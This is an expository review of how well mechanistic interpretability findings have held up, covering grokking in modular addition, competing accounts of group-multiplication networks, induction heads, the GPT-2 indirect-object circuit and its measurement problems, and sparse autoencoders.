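Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock: a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network used in today's language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. It took about 10,000 passes through the training data before it could add pairs it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

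The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. The number *a* gets the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency *k* is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. The middle of the network then combines the coordinates of the two inputs using trigonometric identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

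The last step gives every candidate answer *c* the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

With one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But the network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

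Nanda and colleagues supported this account with measurements at several points in the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple single-frequency formula explained over 85% of the variation in activation. The five predicted waves explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. Removing any one of the five from the outputs made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%. This result is the most persuasive, because a network that also relied on some other method should have got worse.

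Other researchers could test the claim easily. Nanda's team published an annotated notebook with the code and the trained networks, so anyone could repeat the analysis on the original networks. Training a new network takes little computing power, and there are fewer than 13,000 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all instead of relying on a sample that might be unrepresentative. The team got broadly consistent results when it varied the prime number, the number of layers and the amount of training data.

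For addition, the finding that networks represent numbers as waves has held in later work. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the waves in networks that read their inputs one at a time, and *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the analysis to sums of more than two numbers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains mathematically how training produces the waves from random starting weights in two-layer networks. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a few frequencies often dominate in networks that add, while networks that multiply often have weights biased towards either sines or cosines.

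### The clock and the pizza

The exact procedure turned out to be less general. Its trigonometric step multiplies the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention makes easy. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. The first used the method Nanda's team had described, which Zhong and Liu's team call the "clock". The second used a different method, which they call the "pizza".

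The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. But the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre itself, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, which have a different sum. The formulas for the scores show this weakness:

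clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor falls to zero when the two numbers lie opposite each other. Using several circles with different frequencies helps, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with only one circle, it got 33% of the sums right, compared with 91% with three circles.

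They also compared the two formulas with that network's scores, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who tested only the clock formula might well have taken 75% as a decent fit with some noise and concluded that this network also used the clock algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues also examined networks between the two designs, and found that they switched sharply from one algorithm to the other as attention strength and network width changed. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some did not arrange the numbers in circles at all. The clock algorithm has therefore *held with narrower scope*. It recurs in other transformers with ordinary attention, but a modest change in design can produce a different algorithm for the same sums.

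### Representations or cosets

The numbers used in modular addition form a group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the set. One element must leave the others unchanged, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and when three elements are combined in a given order, it must not matter which neighbouring pair is combined first. The rearrangements of a row of objects also form a group, since doing one after another gives a rearrangement. The group S₃ contains the six rearrangements of three objects, and S₅ contains the 120 rearrangements of five. The order in which two rearrangements are combined often changes the result, unlike in modular addition.

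In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the clock is a special case of an algorithm that works for any group. They trained networks to take two elements *a* and *b* and output their combination *ab*, and studied S₅ most closely. The algorithm uses a representation of the group, which assigns a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each element so that multiplying the matrices of *a* and *b* gives the matrix of *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices that rotate a circle by the angle wa form a representation.

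On their account, the network looks up the matrices of the two inputs, *a* and *b*, and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for *abc*⁻¹, where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*. If *c* is the right answer, *abc*⁻¹ is the identity element, and no other element's matrix has a larger trace.

For example, S₃ is the group of rearrangements of three objects. If the objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a turn or a flip of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. The matrix for a turn by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, and the matrix for a flip has trace 0.

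| Candidate *c* | What abc⁻¹ does to the triangle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Nothing | 2 |
| Two of the wrong answers | Turns it by 120° or 240° | −1 |
| The other three wrong answers | Flips it | 0 |

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Their account starts from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. For example, the rearrangements in S₅ that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. One coset of the example subgroup consists of the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5.

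In their networks, each of the two inputs adds an amount to a neuron's total, and the amount is nearly the same for all members of a coset. In one example, the possible amounts are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the two amounts cancel if and only if *ab* moves object 1 to place 5. The neuron fires when the total is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed fires when that total is negative. If either neuron fires, the network can rule out every answer that moves object 1 to place 5. With five objects and five places, 25 such tests are enough to identify any rearrangement.

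### Why both accounts looked sound

A network for S₃ could score each candidate by how many objects it puts in the same place as *ab* does, which amounts to counting shared cosets. The right answer matches on all three objects, two of the wrong answers match on none, and the other three match on one. Subtracting 1 from each count gives 2, −1 and 0, the traces in the table. The two algorithms can therefore produce the same scores even though they work differently inside the network.

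This weakens part of the evidence for representations. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the S₅ network's output scores. One representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, called the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices and is the counterpart of the triangle's turns and flips. But Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets can also produce scores that correlate with such traces.

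Chughtai and colleagues had also looked inside the network. Its 128 neurons divided between the two representations, apart from two that never fired. The researchers could recover the matrix of *ab* from the activations almost perfectly. For the standard representation, the part of the activations matching this matrix accounted for only 11% of the variation in the relevant neurons, yet removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing evenly among 120 answers. Removing the parts that matched only *a* or only *b* made no difference. The algorithm also seemed to fit networks of two designs trained on seven groups, with four seeds each, although the networks did not all use the same representations.

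Stander and colleagues found comparable evidence for cosets. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and compared each neuron with every subgroup (S₅ has 156). More than 99% of the neurons varied at least somewhat less within cosets than overall, and most of these hardly varied within cosets at all. When they removed the neurons without this pattern, 126 of the 128 S₅ networks kept exactly the same accuracy.

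They could not replicate all of the earlier work. Apart from the simple even-or-odd representation, they found no evidence that the network stores matrices or multiplies them. The earlier ablations did not show which algorithm the network used, because activity that follows cosets can occupy the same directions as activity that follows a representation. Removing those directions would damage a network that used either algorithm.

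### A third account, tested with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. Each neuron's weights involve a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. In S₃, the three arrows from the centre of the triangle to its corners form such a set, because every turn or flip moves each arrow onto one of the three. If a neuron measures how far one of these arrows points in a fixed direction after the triangle has moved, the result comes from the entries of a matrix, as the representation account requires. But the result depends only on where the arrow lands, so it is the same for all the rearrangements that send the arrow to the same place, and these form a coset.

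Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one input has this form exactly when it shows both earlier patterns. Their account also explained why networks in Chughtai's work learned one of S₅'s two representations with 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. The common representation needs five vectors, while the rare one needs ten. A complete circuit requires a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common representation takes at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

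They tested the explanations by turning them into mathematical guarantees of accuracy. They first built an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, and calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. They then calculated an upper limit on the error that differences between the idealised network and the real one could cause. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the error can't exceed 6, the real network must be correct on that input, but if the error could be 12, there is no guarantee. A good explanation should also make the calculation shorter than trying every input. In Wu's idealised network, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so checking one pair is enough.

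They tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing pairs of vectors. The method is useful because it revealed which networks the researchers did not understand, and they claim to understand only about half.

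The zero for cosets may reflect gaps in Stander's account rather than errors. In that account, the two amounts must cancel for certain answers, but it doesn't specify what happens for other answers, so the calculation had to assume the worst for them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Although a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, a low one may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. Chughtai's account was also incomplete because it didn't explain how the neurons could multiply matrices.

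Wu and colleagues also ran Stander's causal experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only 0, so no network could solve the task with the coset algorithm. Both teams averaged their results over 128 training runs.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
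|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the learned codes for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons also fire on negative totals | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the loss in both cases, an effect that Stander and colleagues had specifically said representations could not explain. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them supports it only weakly, because networks that use a different algorithm also pass. Testing a network in which the claimed mechanism is impossible provides an excellent null baseline, which few studies of larger models have had.

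Both original accounts are *reinterpreted*. All the networks Wu's team examined showed both patterns, but neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* cites this dispute in its call for a reviewing platform.

### One description for many networks

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) take the harsher view that Stander's work refuted the claim of a universal algorithm based on representations. Wu's results make this hard to accept for S₅, where the same neurons fit both patterns. But McCracken and colleagues also offer a way to connect cosets with the earlier work on addition.

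When the modulus has smaller factors, as 91 does (7 × 13), remainders can identify an answer. A number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets. A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets, but a neuron that follows a single wave is still positive for a run of neighbouring numbers on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset and show that several of them with different frequencies can pick out the answer. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

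This pattern appeared in clocks, pizzas and plain feed-forward networks, with one to four layers and with both prime and composite moduli. This is good evidence that the networks have something in common. But the description covers more networks partly because it is less detailed. It leaves out how a network combines its two inputs, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. To predict which sums a damaged network would get wrong, someone would still need to know which of the two it used.

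### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known example of a small algorithm that researchers have also found in full language models. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace". An attention head in an earlier layer first marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries the mark "preceded by Ada". When "Ada" comes up again, the induction head searches for that mark, finds "Lovelace" and raises its probability.

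In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text without changing its weights. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, models with at least two layers suddenly improved on this measure, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step mechanism, did not show this sudden improvement. They did when the researchers changed the design so that a single layer was enough to build it. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

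"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" says its case is weaker for large models, where most of its evidence is correlational. Induction heads and improved in-context learning may appear at the same point in training because both depend on a third factor.

Induction heads are easy to find again. A standard test feeds a model a random sequence of tokens twice and looks for heads that attend to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. The previous-token heads that Trott compared across seeds carry out the first of the mechanism's two steps. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in all 12 language models they examined, so the claim that language models develop heads with this behaviour has *held*.

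Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a set of examples illustrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. They removed each kind of head and measured how well the models could still learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage, especially in larger models. Because some heads score highly as both kinds, Yin and Steinhardt also tried removing only the induction heads that were not among the strongest function-vector heads. This did little harm, which suggests that earlier ablations of induction heads had partly measured the effect of heads that did both jobs.

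The two studies also measured different abilities: Olsson and colleagues measured prediction of the 500th token in a text, and Yin and Steinhardt measured learning from examples in a prompt. Long texts repeat names and phrases, so a head can improve the first ability by copying. Copying does not help with a prompt such as "hot, cold; tall, short; fast,", because the answer, "slow", has not appeared. Olsson and colleagues had argued that some induction heads also match more abstract patterns, but Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest that these heads are not the main source of learning from examples.

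The claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning is therefore *reinterpreted* for larger models. Induction heads may still matter for how in-context learning develops. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, and they speculate that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one. To test this, researchers would have to stop induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still appeared, since removing heads from a trained model can't show how they developed.

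## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: how far the answer depends on the analyst

Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Their circuit became a standard test case. Later researchers have measured it with other settings, searched for it automatically and asked whether a different circuit would have done just as well.

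### What the heads do

GPT-2 gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

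A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues propose that 26 heads, in seven groups, do roughly this:

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction heads | Use that mark, at the second "John", to signal that the name is a repeat |
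| Duplicate-token heads | Signal the same thing by attending directly to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

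The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a form of activation patching. Into a run on a normal sentence they patched one head's activation from a sentence with three different names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi, and they let the change travel only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the output. The patching score is the change in the logit difference:

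score = (Mary − John after patching) − (Mary − John before patching)

Suppose "Mary" scores 15.0 and "John" 11.4 before patching, and 14.0 and 11.9 afterwards. The logit difference falls from 3.6 to 2.1, giving a score of −1.5, so the head must normally favour "Mary". Patching a negative name mover raises the difference instead. The researchers averaged such scores over many sentences and then checked what the important heads did. When they passed a name through one of the three name movers, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

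### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In one of three tests of their circuit, Wang and colleagues measured its faithfulness by replacing the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But they left the feed-forward layers intact, and the model could not do the task when they removed every feed-forward layer after the first. The 87% is therefore the performance of the circuit's 26 heads and the feed-forward layers together.

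A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, which shows that faithfulness is a weak test. The harder completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares how far performance falls. If the model relies on something outside the circuit, the full model's performance will fall less. The drops were about equal when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets that had no identifiable pattern and left a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference.

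Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter, at least when certain others are missing. All of them passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%. The condition about missing heads is needed because backup name movers compensate for missing name movers. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" in the middle sentence did not increase errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result also exposes a gap in the description, because a model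 that ruled out every repeated name would have none left to choose, yet GPT-2 still chose correctly in 77% of cases. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) investigated this gap by running the circuit on altered prompts.

### How the 87% depends on the measurement

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that anyone who tests a circuit has to make. These include whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them (edges), what to put in place of the ablated activations, and whether to treat each position in the sentence separately. Seven well-known studies had each used a different combination of choices.

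When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit, its score moved a long way from 87%. Ablating edges raised the score. Taking the replacement activations from a single other sentence instead of an average lowered it, as did ignoring positions. Ablating edges at specific positions, the combination closest to what Wang's team had claimed, gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model's did.

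The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 1.2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 5.2 / 6, or 87%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 80% and 120%, which average 100%. Scores for single sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless because they arise when the formula divides by a full-model effect close to zero.

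Some of the choices also change the question being tested. Replacing an activation with zero removes all the information it carried, including any sign that a name should come next, while replacing it with an average over similar sentences removes only the information about which name. Miller and colleagues showed the effect of this choice on tiny transformers compiled from a known program rather than trained. Automatic searches that had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit recovered it perfectly once "correct" was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. A report of a circuit is therefore incomplete unless it states the ablation method.

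### Searching again, and looking at the errors

Automatic searches agree reasonably well with the original analysis. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) found nine heads in its main example, all among Wang's 26. Nine heads picked at random would all be in the circuit less than once in ten million tries. The two papers share an author, so the search was not fully independent. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used another search method and reached "significant but not perfect agreement" with the original.

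All this concerns sentences that GPT-2 completes correctly, which is nearly all of them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also covers those it gets wrong. It compares the full model with Wang's circuit and three circuits found automatically, using average values for the ablated parts. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit chose the right name.

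On this task, the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers. So it can't be explained only by the model's errors tending to be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues then found 63 further combinations of head and position that Wang's circuit was missing. Adding these raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new sentences from 14% to 75%, and lowered the share of correct answers it reproduced by less than half a percentage point.

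The claim that these heads are mostly responsible for the behavior has therefore *held with narrower scope*. Other searches find some of the same heads, and the circuit accounts well for the model's successes on the original kind of sentence. It does little to explain the model's failures, which someone investigating a faulty system would want to understand.

### New sentences, new circuits

Most recent programs estimate the importance of each edge from gradients, average the estimates over a set of sentences and keep the edges with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit found this way is a statistical estimate and should come with a margin of error. They reran one such program on varied data and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits, which is the number of edges in both circuits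 divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of ten edges that share eight have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

| Change to the data | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the same sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Generate new sets of sentences | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Reword the sentences | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Resampling draws sentences from the original set with replacement, so some appear several times and more than a third are usually left out. Oddly, this changed the circuits more than new sentences did. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust than the list of edges from any one sample. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8, which neither model reached on this task.

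Part of the instability comes from the search method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher scored the edges by a different formula, and in GPT-2 and Pythia models their circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as those from the standard method, and often more. They also identified a separate circuit for each sentence and found that sentences built from different templates activate different circuits. Méloux's team may have found high overlap for reworded sentences (see the table) because they averaged over whole datasets, which can hide such differences. If Wu's team is right, the indirect-object circuit that Wang's team reported depends partly on which 15 templates they wrote.

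More data or a better formula would not help if several circuits were equally correct. In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in networks small enough to examine completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in this network that gave the right answer every time. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", in about 536 different ways, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total.

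A network that had to learn several operations at once allowed fewer explanations, so a language model, which has a great deal to learn, may also allow fewer than this toy network. The criteria were also fairly loose, because a circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right outputs by itself, even if the full network never relied on it. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They also say that unstable circuits in GPT-2 are consistent with many right answers but don't prove that many exist, because noise could produce the same pattern.

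### A preregistered test of the analyst's choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, relates the problem to the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Mahale argues that a circuit filed for this purpose would be useful only if a second competent analyst, with the same system and the same tool, would file a compatible one.

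Mahale listed seven choices that such an analyst has to make, took every option from published software, and registered the plan and its pass marks before the main run. The options made 18,480 combinations, called specifications. One option crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the required standard, and the other 8,279 (52.3%) did not. A fixed program then turned each circuit into one of nine short statements, which recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed in size.

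The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of specifications, n is the number that lead to a given statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose four analysts examine a model, and three report "early layers" while one reports "late layers". Then F = 1 − (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since the dissenter disagrees with each of the other three, so three of the six pairs disagree despite the three-to-one majority.

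For GPT-2 the flip rate was 73.2%, when the most that nine statements allow is about 89%. The commonest statement, with 41.1% of the specifications, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The runner-up, with 28.5%, put a sparse circuit in the late layers. Agreeing on a single choice in advance would not have helped much:

| Choice | Options | Flip rate if all analysts use the same option |
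|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective of the search | 6 (a seventh crashed) | 70.2% |
| Threshold for an acceptable circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of the altered sentences | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompt | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of sentences | 5 | 73.1% |

### How much of the disagreement is about size

The median overlap between two of these circuits was only 4%, in large part because the circuits differed so much in size. They ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1%, so a low overlap does not show that the analysts found unrelated mechanisms. The sizes that Mahale reports imply that in 47% of all pairs the larger circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the smaller. Those pairs could not have exceeded 4% even if the smaller circuit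 had always been part of the larger one.

To address this problem, Mahale ran a stricter comparison that dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. Analysts then disagreed about the location (early, middle or late layers) in 27.1% of pairs, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. The 27.1% figure is the better one to remember because a short list and a long list of the same parts don't count as a contradiction.

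In the same comparison, circuits made of randomly chosen edges disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the search does find something real about GPT-2, but it improves only modestly on chance. Disagreement also depended on circuit size. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more never disagreed, while smaller ones disagreed in between a third and three-fifths of pairs.

Other features of the study make its exact percentages hard to generalize. Discarding half the specifications affected the four metrics unevenly. One lost almost none and another lost 78%, so a single metric supplied 52% of the surviving circuits. Mahale also wrote the program that turns circuits into statements. Moving the boundaries between its size classes barely changed the result, but its statements describe only a circuit's location and size, not its function. Two analysts could both find that GPT-2 suppresses the repeated name and still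 get different statements. The study has one author and covers one task in one small model.

### Could different circuits do the same thing?

If many circuits carry out the same computation, disagreement about their edges may not matter. The best evidence for this is in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They searched for circuits separately with rare and common words and found different edges for each, which made it look as if the models used a special mechanism for rare words.

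Bayat Makou and colleagues then tried each circuit on words from the other frequency ranges. Edges found for only one range gave 81–97% as much benefit on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. Repeated searches with words from the same range also gave different edges. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to use separate parts for two rules, and the tests distinguished those circuits.

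Mahale anticipated the objection and checked which sentences each circuit got right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of the sentences. Two independent circuits that are each right 72% of the time would agree about that often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

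This answers the objection only in part. A third of the circuits had just 10 edges, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time. If "right" means preferring "Mary" to "John", that is about what chance would give, and such circuits will disagree whatever mechanism the model uses. Bayat Makou's circuits, by contrast, nearly all kept at least 80% of their model's accuracy. Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, are a fairer test. They too agreed hardly more than chance predicts, so their mistakes fell on different sentences. That fits the finding by Zhang's team that circuits can reproduce a model's correct answers without making the same errors. Running Bayat Makou's transfer tests on Mahale's circuits would show whether the accurate ones have a common core, but nobody has done this yet.

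A group of directions in a model's activations may be a steadier finding than a list of edges. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for such a group that controls the choice of name. Intervening on the group at the last word reversed the answer in six models, including three sizes of GPT-2. The size of the group still depended on a cutoff the researchers had to choose.

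### Agreement as a standard for documents

Mahale turns the flip-rate study into a rule for regulators. A provider lists and runs every defensible way of doing the analysis, and may file a statement only if at least 80% of them lead to it. Stricter thresholds are 90% and 95%. The statement about the indirect-object circuit fails because only 41.1% of the analyses lead to it. Mahale also tried simpler statements meant for people affected by a decision, who have a right under the Act to "clear and meaningful explanations". Even the simplest, which had only two possible versions, reached only 73%.

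These percentages come from Mahale, not the law, and neither of the passages quoted from the Act mentions circuits. A provider could try to describe a system's general logic without them. The rule's main attraction is that a regulator would not have to decide which method is correct. The provider would have to show how much the result depends on the method, which readers cannot tell from a single circuit diagram.

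The rule's weakness is that analysts can agree and all be wrong. In Mahale's own data, random circuits with 1,000 edges or more always received the same statement, because a circuit that large touches every part of the model, so they would pass the rule with 100% agreement. A usable standard would also have to require that a statement beat random circuits of the same size and predict the model's behavior on new inputs, including its mistakes. Mahale has registered a repeat of the study on Pythia-160m, with success criteria fixed in advance, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

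## Features reported in closed models and retested in open ones

Anyone can download GPT-2 and rerun the experiments on its indirect-object circuit. But some of the best-known interpretability findings concern Anthropic's closed Claude models, so outsiders can test them only in other models, usually much smaller ones. Researchers have tested two of these findings this way several times. One is that a sparse autoencoder can extract many understandable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and the other is that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes before it writes the line.

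### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations at one point in a network, a list x of perhaps several thousand numbers. Its first half, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature. The second half, the decoder, gives every feature a fixed direction d and adds up the directions in proportion to the activations. Leaving out a constant, the reconstruction is x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, and training adjusts both halves to lower

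loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active features.

The formula has no term for meaning, so the description of the activations that it favours may not be the one the network uses, which is the one researchers hope to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has an activation of 1, the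 penalty for the first description is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature lies along the diagonal, so it needs an activation of √2 and its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the combination even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

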